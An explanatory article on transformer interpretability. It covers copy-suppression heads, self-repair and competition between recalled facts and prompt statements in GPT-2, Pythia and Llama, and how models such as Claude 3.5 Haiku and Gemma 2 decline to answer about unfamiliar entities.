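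Suppose a name-mover head divides its attention equally between "Mary" and "John", and adds 10 times its attention weight to each name's logit. Each logit gains 5. A subtracting head could then subtract 4 from the logit for "John", which leaves a gain of 1. A redirecting head could instead lower the name-mover head's pre-softmax attention score for "John" by 3, which cuts the attention weight from 0.5 to about 0.05 and the gain to about 0.5.

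The difference becomes clearer if the name-mover head writes twice as strongly.

| | Gain for "John" at strength 10 | Gain for "John" at strength 20 |
|---|---|---|
| No suppression | 5 | 10 |
| Subtracting head | 1 | 6 |
| Redirecting head | 0.5 | 0.9 |

When the strength is doubled, most of the extra support gets past the subtracting head. The redirecting head removes about 90 per cent of the gain at either strength, as a nearly closed gate would.

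The numbers are invented, and the resemblance to a gate is limited. Attention weights sum to one, so most of the weight removed from "John" goes to "Mary", whereas closing one of the robot's gates does not open another. The redirecting head also subtracts at an earlier stage by lowering an attention score, so another component could reopen the path by raising that score by 3. The redirection affects only the heads that respond to the signal, so other heads can still write "John" to the stream.

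### How copy suppression works

The negative name-mover heads seem to make the model worse, since they lower the logit of the right answer. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) explained this in *Copy Suppression* by studying one of these heads, L10H7 (head 7 in layer 10, counting from zero), on ordinary web text.

Their example is the phrase "All's fair in love and". L10H7 acts on it in three steps.

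1. Earlier components predict that the next word is "love", which has already appeared in the text.
2. L10H7 responds to that prediction by attending to the earlier "love".
3. The head writes to the residual stream in a direction that lowers the logit of "love", which makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

The head's weights support this description. McDougall and colleagues calculated how attending to each token in the vocabulary would change the model's logits. For 84.7 per cent of tokens, the attended token's own logit was among the ten that fell most. They also calculated which earlier token would attract the most attention when the model was predicting a particular token. For 95.7 per cent of the vocabulary, it was the predicted token itself.

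To measure how much of the head's behaviour this explains, they removed everything the head does except copy suppression. They then compared the resulting change in the model's predictions with the change from replacing the head's direct effect with its average:

share explained = 1 − (change when only copy suppression remains ÷ change when the whole direct effect is replaced)

The result was 76.9 per cent when change was measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Using the absolute change in the model's prediction error instead gives only 45 per cent.

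Copy suppression improves the model's predictions on average, but L10H7 worsens them almost as often as it improves them. One possible benefit is reduced overconfidence. Without the head's direct effect, GPT-2 Small went from overconfident overall to underconfident.

In the name task, the name-mover heads have already put "Mary" ahead by the time L10H7 acts, so L10H7 suppresses "Mary", but not enough to change the model's top choice. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found the opposite effect in Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from throughout training. Both names are already strongly predicted when Pythia's copy suppression heads act, and the heads help the model answer correctly by lowering the logit of the name that appears more often, which is the wrong one.

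*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists two copy suppression heads in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, one that lowers the score of the wrong name and one that lowers the score of the right name. A copy suppression head therefore does not necessarily favour the correct candidate. Which word it suppresses depends on the predictions of earlier components and the words in the text.

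Copy suppression is also limited, because the head's attention to a token cannot exceed 1. A strong enough prediction can therefore remain the model's top prediction despite the suppression, as in the tea and coffee example.

### Why removing a head may change little

When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the three name-mover heads with averages, the logit difference on the name task fell by only 5 per cent. Later heads compensated, an effect researchers call self-repair.

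Copy suppression accounts for part of the self-repair in this task. Without the name-mover heads, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so L10H7 and a similar head, L11H10, attend less to "Mary" and subtract less from its logit. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39 per cent of the self-repair to these two heads.

The backup name-mover heads compensate differently. They normally attend less to a name that the name-mover heads have copied. When the name-mover heads are missing, the backup heads attend more to "Mary" and raise its logit.

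Self-repair also occurs outside the name task. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers knocked out a whole attention layer during factual recall, another layer's effect increased. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda removed individual heads from several models on ordinary text and found self-repair in many later layers. The repair was incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next, though it sometimes more than made up for the missing head.

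Some of this compensation happens without any other component reacting. Removing a head often makes the residual stream smaller, so the model's final rescaling enlarges everything that remains. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15 and the removed head supplied 0.5 of it. If the rescaling enlarges the rest by 2 per cent, the logit becomes 14.5 × 1.02, or 14.79, so it falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may cause about 30 per cent of self-repair.

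They also found MLP neurons that normally erase part of what earlier components write, but erase less when that earlier output is missing. As with copy suppression, the amount of suppression depends on the signal being suppressed.

Self-repair complicates any comparison with the basal ganglia, where researchers often infer what a part does from the effects of damaging it. A transformer can compensate for damage while computing a single token, without learning anything, whereas a brain may adapt in the weeks after an injury.

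### Copying develops before suppression

The circuit in a finished model does not show how its parts developed. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) tracked several Pythia models' performance on the name task during training. They counted an answer as correct if the model gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated name, so random guessing would score 50%.

The 160-million-parameter model's accuracy started near 50 per cent, had fallen to 31.7 per cent after 2,000 training steps, and later rose to nearly 100 per cent. Its predictions of ordinary text improved throughout this dip. The dip concerns only which of the two names the model preferred, since at the lowest point its most likely next token was neither name in almost 99 per cent of cases.

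The dip also appeared in nine other training runs of the same size, which used different random seeds, data orders or starting weights. Their average accuracy at the lowest point was 27.7 per cent.

#### The second mention changes its effect

Dahiya and Blondin disrupted the model's internal state at the second mention of the repeated name. In one version they inserted the state from a sentence with a different name, and in another they inserted random numbers of the same overall size.

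| Mean logit difference | At the lowest point | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | −0.753 | +3.790 |
| State from another sentence | +0.200 | −0.333 |
| Random state | +0.167 | −0.336 |

A positive number means the model prefers the correct name. Disrupting the second mention removed the preference for the wrong name early in training and the preference for the correct name at the end. The two replacements had nearly the same effect, so the change came from losing the original state, not from the name in the other sentence. The effect of disrupting the first mention, the correct name or a control position did not reverse over training.

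The experiment replaces everything the model represents at the second mention, so it cannot show which piece of information matters. To find the components that cause the early errors, the researchers selected 21 heads that seemed to favour the repeated name. On new sentences, they replaced the heads' outputs with averages from sentences without a repeated name, which raised the logit difference by 0.804.

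They then changed only what these heads read at the first mention of the repeated name. The original name's logit fell by 2.03, and the substitute's rose by 2.26. This is good evidence that the heads copy the name they read.

#### Giving the early model a mature suppressing head

In the fully trained model, L8H9 contributes more than any other head to the correct preference. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* lists it as a helpful copy suppression head. It puts 93.4 per cent of its attention on the second mention of the repeated name and directly and strongly lowers that name's logit. When the model's accuracy was at its lowest during training, the head gave that mention 0.9 per cent of its attention and had almost no direct effect on the logit. About 1,000 steps later, as accuracy began to recover, its attention to that mention had reached 84.9 per cent.

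Multiplying the early head's output by 16 moved the logit difference only from −0.753 to −0.535, so the early head is not simply a weaker version of the mature one. Dahiya and Blondin therefore copied the mature head's learned parameters into the early model, changing nothing else. They did the same with the corresponding head in two larger models.

| Model size | Early logit difference | With the mature head | Share of the total improvement |
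|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters | −0.753 | +0.849 | 35.3% |
| 410 million parameters | −0.702 | +1.876 | 67.9% |
| 1 billion parameters | −0.543 | +0.984 | 40.5% |

The last column compares the gain with the full improvement between the lowest point and the end of training. As a control, the researchers transplanted eight other heads together, which closed at most 10.7 per cent of the gap in any of the three models, so the maturity of the transplanted parameters does not by itself explain the gain.

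A single head accounts for only part of the recovery. In the 410-million-parameter model, adding eight mature heads that promote the correct name raised the share from 67.9 to 88.1 per cent. When the researchers replaced L8H9's output with its average in the finished 160-million-parameter model, the logit difference fell by 2.66, but accuracy remained at 78 per cent.

L8H9 may both subtract from the repeated name directly and redirect later heads. Its output points against the repeated name, but replacing that output also changes the input to later heads, so the measured drop of 2.66 combines the two effects.

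#### Why suppression might come later

McDougall and colleagues suggested that negative heads might form to correct simple copying by earlier heads. They proposed checking whether negative heads and copying develop together during training as one test of this idea. The Pythia results fit the idea, since L8H9 became active soon after copying began to cause errors. But Dahiya and Blondin chose the head for its effect on the name task, and they did not test whether copying causes suppression to develop.

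The training data can produce a similar dip, as an experiment with small transformers showed. The models trained on sequences of three symbols. Most sequences required the model to copy the last symbol, but if the first symbol reappeared at the end, the correct answer was the middle one. In all ten runs, accuracy on the rarer rule fell below chance during training. A model that learns a common rule first will get the exceptions wrong until it learns to override that rule.

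In these Pythia models, the copying heads affected the output earlier in training than the main suppressing head did, so the models had to learn suppression separately. The order differs in the basal ganglia account, where inhibition is the starting condition and an action must be released from it. This comparison is an inference, and it compares a model's training with the operation of an adult brain.

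Other results suggest that the pattern is common but not universal. Two GPT-2 models trained by another group showed the same order, with different suppressing heads. In a test of subject-verb agreement, however, the effect of the intervention stayed small and positive throughout training.

### Can suppression that waits for a prediction be tonic?

Tonic suppression in a transformer would be active by default, and copy suppression does not seem to be. McDougall and colleagues replaced the signal that L10H7 receives from the name-mover heads with a signal from sentences about unrelated names. The difference between its attention to "Mary" and its attention to "John" fell to 0.08. For L11H10, the difference fell to 0.0006. The heads' focus on "Mary" thus depends on earlier heads promoting that name.

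The head runs on every token, so the mechanism is always available, but it suppresses a particular word mostly when the model is already predicting that word. By the definition used for the basal ganglia, this suppression is reactive, not tonic.

The GPR model of the basal ganglia also has a reactive part, which inhibits an action more as its rivals' salience grows and so holds back the losing actions. L10H7 instead suppresses "love" more as "love" itself gains support, which limits the leading candidate.

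These experiments could have missed a weak tonic effect. A head that attended equally to both names might still suppress both, and the difference in attention would be zero. Replacing a head's output with its average also preserves anything the head writes constantly, as Wang and colleagues point out, so this method would show no effect if a head lowered the same logits by the same amount on every prompt. Setting the output to zero would reveal such a contribution.

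The S-inhibition heads are not clearly tonic either. Their position signal can favor skipping the first name or the second, and values in between favor neither. The basal ganglia, by contrast, inhibit every option at rest.

### Release, selection and a common scale

L10H7 and L11H10 come close to disinhibition, since one suppressing head weakens the other. When L10H7 lowers the support for a predicted word, L11H10 has less to respond to and suppresses the word less. But L10H7 has already suppressed the word, so this limits double suppression rather than releasing the word.

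The backup name-mover heads are another partial match for basal ganglia disinhibition. The name-mover heads suppress the backup heads' copying, and a researcher can release it by removing the name-mover heads. But nobody has shown that the intact model releases the backup heads to promote a name, and the name-mover heads normally promote the same name themselves.

The S-inhibition heads come closest to a separate selector. Reversing their signal reverses the choice, while the name-mover heads can still copy either name. But the selection is spread over four heads in two layers. When Merullo and colleagues removed the most important component of a single S-inhibition head, the name-mover head's preference for the correct name usually fell by only 7 to 14 per cent.

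These heads also pass on information about which name appeared twice, rather than comparing how strongly each name is supported. This works only when repetition marks the wrong answer. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated "Mary" as well, the model gave "John" the higher probability 23 per cent of the time. A basal ganglia channel, by contrast, can be selected because of anything that raises its salience.

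L10H7 responds to something like salience. It attends more to a word when the model currently predicts that word more strongly, which suggests a common scale of support before the final layer. But when McDougall and colleagues let the head's attention depend only on how strongly the stream already predicted each word, they recovered just 25 per cent of its effect. Adding related word forms and adjustments for individual tokens raised this to 61 per cent. The head must also use other information from the stream, and they could not identify what that information represents.

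## How a recalled fact competes with a statement in the prompt

In the name task, both candidates appear in the prompt, but a prompt can also conflict with something the model learned in training. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) uses false statements like "The capital of Poland is London" to create such conflicts. The model then has to name the capital, and it can either copy "London" or recall "Warsaw".

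In *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024), Ortu, Jin and colleagues extended the test to many kinds of facts. One of their prompts reads "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". GPT-2 Small assigned a higher probability to the false answer than to the true one in 96 per cent of 10,000 prompts of this form. Pythia 6.9B, which has about 60 times as many parameters, did so in about 70 per cent.

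### Measuring each head's push

Because a logit is a sum, Ortu and colleagues could convert each head's output at the last word of the prompt into its contribution to either answer. They then took a difference:

push toward copying = head's contribution to "Indonesian" − head's contribution to "English"

A positive result means the head favours the copied answer over the fact, and a negative result means the reverse. In GPT-2 Small, the first five layers hardly affect which answer is favoured. In later layers, attention heads contribute more than MLPs, and a few heads account for most of the effect. Four heads in layers 9 and 10 strongly favour the copied answer. L10H7 and L11H10, the two copy-suppressing heads from the name task, supply about 70 per cent of the total contribution in favour of the fact.

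These two heads attend mostly to "Indonesian", as the copying heads do, but they lower the false answer's logit by an average of 1.13 and 1.05, more than any other head does. They don't raise the true answer's logit, so they make it relatively more likely only by suppressing the copied answer.

### Multiplying an attention weight by five

In each of the two heads, Ortu and colleagues then changed the attention weight from the last word of the prompt to the false answer. Multiplying both weights by 5 raised the share of factual answers in GPT-2 Small from 4 to 50 per cent. In Pythia 6.9B, the same change to three heads raised it from 30 to 50 per cent. Removing the two GPT-2 heads cut factual answers from 4.13 to 0.65 per cent.

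The researchers multiplied the weights after the softmax, so the head's other weights did not shrink to compensate. Any weight that started above 0.2 therefore ended above 1, which is impossible in normal use. The experiment shows the direction of these heads' effect, but the unedited model may be unable to produce an effect that large.

The original data also had a flaw. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the experiment. When they left out the false statement, GPT-2 Small's top prediction was the true answer for only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts, so the model may have had no fact to recall for the rest. They rebuilt the dataset without the prompts the model had got wrong and found a similar result, with factual answers rising from 5 to 46 per cent.

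### The same heads suppress true statements

The heads that favour facts might detect falsehoods, or they might suppress all copying. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, tested these explanations against each other by putting the true answer in the prompt. If the heads suppressed only falsehoods, strengthening them should not make the model's answer worse when the prompt says that Australia's official language is English.

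Multiplying the attention weights by 5 lowered GPT-2 Small's rate of true answers to below 90 per cent, and multiplying them by 10 lowered it to below 70 per cent. Pythia 6.9B also fell below 70 per cent at a factor of 10, and its wrong answers were mostly "the" or "also". General damage from the edit probably doesn't explain the drop in GPT-2, because the model mostly went on copying when the researchers strengthened random heads in the same layers by up to 10 times.

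Wiegman, Perotti and colleagues (2025) reach a different conclusion about GPT-2 in *Reproducibility Study of "Competition of Mechanisms"*. They describe the heads as copy regulators that penalize copying a falsehood and reward copying a fact. This is hard to reconcile with the result from Campregher and colleagues, because strengthening heads that reward copying a fact should have made the true answer more common.

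Much of the apparent recall in GPT-2 may also be copying. The subject contains the answer in 62 per cent of its prompts, as "Microsoft Office 2007" contains "Microsoft". With the weights multiplied by 10, GPT-2 gave the true answer to 71 per cent of these prompts but only 23 per cent of the others. In 45 per cent of the others, it gave neither the true nor the false answer. The competition in GPT-2 may therefore often be between two words it could copy. Pythia 6.9B shows more evidence of recall. When the subject did not contain the answer, strengthening Pythia's heads raised the share of factual answers from about 30 to about 40 per cent.

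Some MLP neurons suppress copying too. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, studied "entropy neurons", which change a model's confidence in its prediction but have little effect on the ranking of tokens. They replaced the outputs of 12 such neurons in the last layer of Microsoft's Phi-1.5 with averages. The model then switched to the copied answer in 0.4 per cent of the cases where it had recalled the fact, and in 2.5 per cent of the cases where it had given neither answer. These effects are larger than those of random neurons but much smaller than those of the attention heads.

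### How much the wording matters

In the original prompts, the second sentence repeats the first up to the missing word, which strongly encourages copying. Campregher and colleagues rewrote one or both sentences to vary this, for example changing "iPhone was developed by Google" to "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google."

| First sentence | Second sentence | Factual answers, unedited | Weights × 5 | Weights × 10 |
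|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 4.1% | 50.3% | 52.7% |
| Original | "Consider" | 6.0% | 61.8% | 39.2% |
| "Consider" | Original | 21.9% | 76.5% | 54.3% |
| "Consider" | "Consider" | 0.5% | 29.0% | 44.8% |

Strengthening the heads helped the recalled fact compete with the prompt's statement in every case. But rewriting only the first sentence increased factual answers fivefold with no change to the model, and rewriting both sentences almost eliminated factual answers.

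Turning the second sentence into a question had an even larger effect. When Dotsinski and colleagues asked GPT-2 Small "What company developed iPhone?" after the false statement, it gave the true answer about half the time, about as often as with the attention edit, though on a partly different set of prompts. Changing the first word had less effect. Replacing "Redefine" with "Review" lowered the share of factual answers to 1.9 per cent, and replacing it with "Assess" raised it to 6.4 per cent.

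Newer models are also sensitive to wording. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Larger models tended to rely more on memory, but the pattern varied between model families. In Qwen3-14B, rephrasing the question changed the share of recalled answers by 95 percentage points. Inserting about 128 tokens of irrelevant text on plant cells between the false statement and the question raised Pythia 2.8B's rate of copying the statement from 29 to 93 per cent. In other families, the same text often reduced copying.

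Whether a model answers from memory or from the prompt depends so much on wording that the results do not fit a fixed priority for either. For the same reason, any single percentage from these experiments is a poor guide to how a model resolves such conflicts in general.

### Heads that specialize by subject

In GPT-2 Small, each of the main heads consistently favours either the copied answer or the true one, though it pushes harder for some kinds of answer than for others. Campregher and colleagues found more specialization in Pythia 6.9B. L24H5, for example, favours the copied answer when the answer is a place and the true one when it is a language. Its average push over the whole dataset is only 0.03, which makes it easy to dismiss, but its push on individual prompts is often much larger, with a standard deviation of 0.78.

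The difference could be due to size, but the two models also differ in architecture and training data. Campregher and colleagues say a proper test would compare models of several sizes from one family.

The heads' specialization limits the attention edit. Dotsinski and colleagues sorted GPT-2's prompts by topic and found that strengthening heads L10H7 and L11H10 made the fact win mainly for cars, computers and telecoms. Car and computer product names usually begin with the company's name, so the model can copy the answer from the subject. In all other topics, the false answer still won most of the time.

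### The pattern in Llama 3.1 8B

Dotsinski and colleagues also ran the test on Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model only slightly larger than Pythia 6.9B. The two answers still compete, but later in the network. The first 15 of its 32 layers have almost no effect on either answer's logit. Support for both then rises slowly until about layer 20, and the last layer alone supplies about half of each answer's final logit. The later timing seems common, since Fouilhé and colleagues found that the two answers separate clearly only in the second half of the network in every model family they tested.

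In Llama, one head strongly favours copying the statement in the prompt, while support for the fact is spread over many heads. Switching off the copying head, or strengthening the two heads that most favour the fact, raised factual answers only from 15 to 22 per cent. Dotsinski and colleagues could not tell whether Llama spreads this computation over more components than GPT-2 does, or whether converting each component's output to logits misses some of the components that affect the answer.

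### How an answer can win without any component choosing it

*Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) studies how models recall facts when nothing in the prompt contradicts them. For a prompt such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", some attention heads respond to the subject and promote words related to the Colosseum, including "Italy" and "Rome". Others respond to the relation and promote many countries, including "Italy" and "Spain". Because the model adds these contributions together, "Italy" can have the highest total even if neither group ranks it first.

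The next table applies this idea to the Australian example, with invented numbers. It adds a head that copies from the prompt and one that suppresses copies.

| Component | English | Indonesian | French | Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject head | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Relation head | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Copying head | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Suppressing head | −0.15 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3.85 | 4.5 | 3 | 2.8 |
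| Total, suppressing head × 5 | 3.25 | 2.5 | 3 | 2.8 |
| Total, suppressing head × 10 | 2.5 | 0 | 3 | 2.8 |

With the suppressing head at normal strength, the top answer is "Indonesian". With that head five times as strong, the top answer is "English", although no component ranks it first. The subject head ranks "Sydney" first, the relation head "French" and the copying head "Indonesian". The suppressing head even lowers "English" slightly.

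The measure that Ortu and colleagues used would nevertheless count the suppressing head as favouring the fact, because −0.5 − (−0.15) is −0.35. The measure compares only two answers, but weakening "Indonesian" also helps every other candidate, and at ten times the strength "French" becomes the top answer. This may be why GPT-2 so often gave neither answer when researchers strengthened its suppressing heads and the subject did not contain the true answer.

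The example is simpler than a real model, where strengthening a head in layer 10 also changes the input to the heads in layer 11. But it shows that a model can produce one definite answer without any part that compares the candidates and picks one. This is the simplest form of distributed competition, in which parts of the model make opposing contributions to a shared output.

### What could still be setting the strengths

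The sum does not show why each head contributes as much as it does. Suppose that an earlier component halves the copying head's attention to "Indonesian". The copying head then contributes 2 instead of 4, and the total for "Indonesian" falls to 2.5, below the 3.85 for "English". The final sum still consists of opposed contributions, but the earlier component determined the outcome. If that component wrote nothing in the direction of either word, its own contribution to the sum would be zero, and Ortu and colleagues' method would miss it.

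The strengths do depend on earlier layers. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, identified the four heads in Google's Gemma-2b with the largest effect on copying when the prompt contained a single false sentence. When a coherent paragraph supported the falsehood, two of the four had the opposite effect. The effects of changing several heads were also not additive. Changing the most effective head raised the probability of the recalled answer from 0.03 to 0.12, and changing the top three raised it to 0.24, but changing the top ten raised it only to 0.14. These results do not show that any single component controls the heads.

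Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, found something closer to a single control in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the model on false statements, each followed by an instruction either to ignore the statement or to rely only on it. Patching the attention outputs in layers 12 to 16 from one version of a prompt into the other was enough to switch the answer. The answer from the prompt had a low probability until after layer 24, which suggests that the earlier layers set whether the model uses the prompt or its memory, and later layers retrieve the answer.

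Minder and colleagues then looked for a single direction in the residual stream after layer 16 that carried this setting. They removed the written instruction and set the value along that direction to 6 to make the model answer from the prompt, or to −6 to make it answer from memory. The model gave the right answer under both settings for 83 per cent of questions, compared with 95 per cent when it had the written instruction. The same direction worked for 73 per cent of questions in the ordinary chat version of Llama, without the special training. They also found similar directions in Gemma 2 and Mistral models.

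This control acts at about the depth where Dotsinski and colleagues saw almost no effect on either answer in the same family of models. The two experiments used different prompts, so the comparison is an inference, but it suggests that measuring pushes on the logits can miss an upstream control.

Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, also switched models between copying and recall by adding a vector at early or middle layers. Restoring recall took a vector ten times as strong as inducing copying did. It worked only when they added the vector at the false answer itself, and it made the models' text less fluent. A vector that strong may simply garble the word the model would otherwise copy, so the switch to recall is weaker evidence for a control signal than the switch to copying.

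Minder and colleagues found a direction that can control the choice, but their experiment does not show what sets the value along that direction in an ordinary conflict. Their training prompts included an instruction about which source to use, whereas the only such instruction in the Australian prompt is the word "Redefine". Many heads in the earlier layers could jointly set the value, in which case the competition would still be distributed across heads but would happen earlier.

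## A default of declining to answer that recognition switches off

Copy suppression is reactive, so it is a poor match for the tonic inhibition of the basal ganglia. A better match is how a model handles questions it may not be able to answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined such questions in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small chat model Anthropic released in October 2024. They found features that favour declining by default, and other features that inhibit these when the model recognizes the subject of the question.

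### Michael Batkin and Michael Jordan

When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku replies that it is sorry but can find no record of a sports figure with that name. When it has to continue the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it writes "Pickleball". Guessing makes sense there because sentences that begin this way usually name a sport. Later training, which turned the text predictor into an assistant, discouraged such guesses in conversation.

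To find what stops the model from guessing, Lindsey and colleagues drew an attribution graph, which maps the features behind one output token and shows how much each feature raises or lowers the others. At the first word of the apology, features related to sports support naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features supports the apology and outweighs them.

The "can't answer" features get input from features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant, and from "unknown name" features, which respond to the name itself and to a general feature for first names. Neither input depends on evidence that Batkin is obscure. The model therefore seems to treat a question as unanswerable, and a name as unfamiliar, unless something overrides this.

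Michael Jordan's name overrides the default of declining to answer. Features specific to Jordan activate "known answer" and "known entity" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" group. With that group weak or silent, the model answers "Basketball".

### A familiar name without an answer

The same circuit may explain some of the model's false statements. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, one of Lindsey's co-authors, it declined to answer. The "known answer" features were inactive for Batson but weakly active for Karpathy. Recognizing Karpathy's name may have weakened the default of declining, even though the model could not name one of his papers.

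Lindsey and colleagues tested the account by changing features in Claude itself.

| Question | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Strengthen "known answer" features | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Jordan's sport | Inhibit "known answer" features | Sometimes replies with a word like "Hypothetical" |
| Jordan's sport | Activate "unknown name" features | Does not decline |
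| Batson's paper | Strengthen "known answer" features | Invents an answer |
| Karpathy's paper | Strongly inhibit "known answer" features | Eventually declines |

Four of the five results fit this account, but the third does not, because an unfamiliar name should push the model toward declining. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

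Errors like the one about Karpathy may be hard to train away. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) studied false answers from two open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the prediction changed. A large change meant the error came from an association with the subject, as when a model says Barack Obama was born in Chicago. Inside the model, these errors looked much like correct recall. Training a model to decline worked for only 33 per cent of them, compared with 82 per cent of errors without such an association.

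Llama made errors based on an association in 1 per cent of its answers about the least popular subjects and 14 per cent of its answers about the most popular. Because these errors are most common for famous subjects, a default of declining to answer that familiarity switches off would offer little protection against them.

### What attribution graphs leave out

An attribution graph describes a substitute for the model. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) train features to stand in for the model's MLP neurons. The substitute for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. For each prompt they study, the researchers add correction terms that make the outputs match exactly. Nobody can interpret these terms, and the substitute may still produce the outputs by a different mechanism. The researchers also prune each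 graph to make it readable, which typically removes about nine-tenths of its nodes and a fifth of the behaviour it explains.

Attention is a more serious gap for this comparison, because the graphs keep every attention weight fixed at its value on the prompt. They show what information moved between words but not why it moved. If some component in Claude suppressed "Basketball" by directing attention away from "Jordan", much as the S-inhibition heads do with a repeated name, the graphs would not show it.

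Lindsey and colleagues say the method gives them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their published cases from these successes. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that a graph takes a person a few hours to understand, even for a prompt of only tens of words. The published graphs therefore cover only a handful of the many conversations in which the default may operate.

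### Known and unknown names in Gemma 2

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) found independent evidence in Google's open Gemma 2 models. They first asked the base model, which was trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant, to complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got every fact wrong.

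They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a short list of active features. For each feature, they calculated a score at the last token of the name:

unknown score = share of unknown names that activate the feature − share of known names that activate it

A feature that is active for 70 per cent of unknown names and 10 per cent of known ones would have an unknown-name score of 0.6. The known-name score reverses the subtraction. To find features that work for every kind of entity, the researchers took the lowest of each feature's four scores and chose the feature with the highest minimum. The top feature for known entities responds to "Yellow Submarine" as a Beatles song, and the top feature for unknown entities responds to "Turquoise Submarine".

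The researchers steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, by adding each feature's direction to the residual stream. Adding the unknown-entity direction made the model decline nearly every question about unknown entities, and could even make it decline to say where LeBron James was born. Adding the known-entity direction only slightly reduced how often the model declined, but it led the model to invent a birth date for a made-up player, Wilson Brown. When the researchers prevented every component from writing along the unknown-entity direction, the model declined much less often.

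Steering with features from the base model changed how often the chat model declined to answer, a behaviour that chat training encourages. Ferrando and colleagues infer that chat training repurposed an existing mechanism for recognizing names. The inference is reasonable, but the steering was about twice as large as the residual stream, and steering that strong might work through a mechanism the model does not normally use.

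### A strong push and a weak natural effect

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested for this problem. They first repeated the steering, and Gemma 2 2B went from declining 33 per cent of questions about unknown entities to declining 79 per cent. When they then set the unknown-entity feature to a value near the top of its natural range, at the name only, the rate rose by 1.5 percentage points, too little to distinguish from no effect. A value beyond the natural range raised it by 12 points.

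In another experiment, they paired questions about known and unknown entities and swapped a single internal value between them. Giving the known-entity question the value from the unknown-entity question should make the model decline, and the reverse swap should make it answer. The table shows how much each swap raised or lowered the model's tendency to decline, as a share of the difference between the two questions without a swap.

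| Value swapped | Making a known entity look unknown | Making an unknown entity look known |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma | 12% | 7% |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma | 5% | 20% |
| Average difference between known and unknown, Gemma | 27% | 61% |
| Average difference between known and unknown, Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |

None of the effects in the first two rows is clearly different from zero. Researchers can use the two features to steer the model effectively, but the model does not seem to rely much on either one alone. The average difference is a broader direction that captures more of what separates known names from unknown ones. In Gemma, making an unknown entity look known along this direction removed most of the difference, as a disinhibition account would predict. In Llama it removed almost none, perhaps because later components compensated or other tokens carried the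 same information.

Che and Li found the same weakness with a different test of the known-entity feature. Gemma answered questions about a video game more accurately when they used its common name, "Battlefield Play4Free", than when they used the rarer "BFP4F". Across 500 pairs like this, the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying the full internal state from the common name to the rare one recovered nearly all of this gain, but copying the feature's value alone recovered none.

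Che and Li's results do not apply directly to Claude, where Lindsey and colleagues changed groups of features. Those changes were unusually strong, though, so they too may be better evidence of what can control whether Claude declines than of what normally does. Che and Li also cite a replication by Vicentino (2026), in which steering single features in a Qwen model did not make the model's confidence more accurate.

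### Other reasons to decline

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes Claude 3.5 Haiku declining to answer a question it could answer. With the instruction "You are a preschool student", it replied that it did not know the square root of 27 and suggested playing with blocks. Without the instruction, it gave the correct answer, 3√3.

In the attribution graph, features for playing a child and a feature for problems that "cannot easily be solved" both strengthened the "I don't know" pathway. The difficulty feature was also active when the instruction described a graduate student, but the model still answered, so difficulty alone was not enough to make it decline. The feature was inactive for the square root of 25, which the model answered as a preschooler, and activating it there made the model more likely to decline in that role. Anthropic presents this as an early result from a single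 graph. It suggests that several influences add up in the pathway and that some are unrelated to missing knowledge.

A model may also have more than one such pathway. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes evidence that a model's activity involves different directions when it declines for different reasons, though these directions share a core of features.

### Models with a different default

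A model can recognize names without using that recognition to decide whether to answer. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, tested 12 chat models from four families on Polish people and places. In every family, internal activity distinguished real names from invented ones before the model began its answer. Brzezinka then sampled 1,600 answers from the largest model in each family. Three of the four models never declined to answer. The fourth, Google's Gemma-4-12B, declined 44 per cent of the time when asked about real entities and 62 per cent when asked about invented ones.

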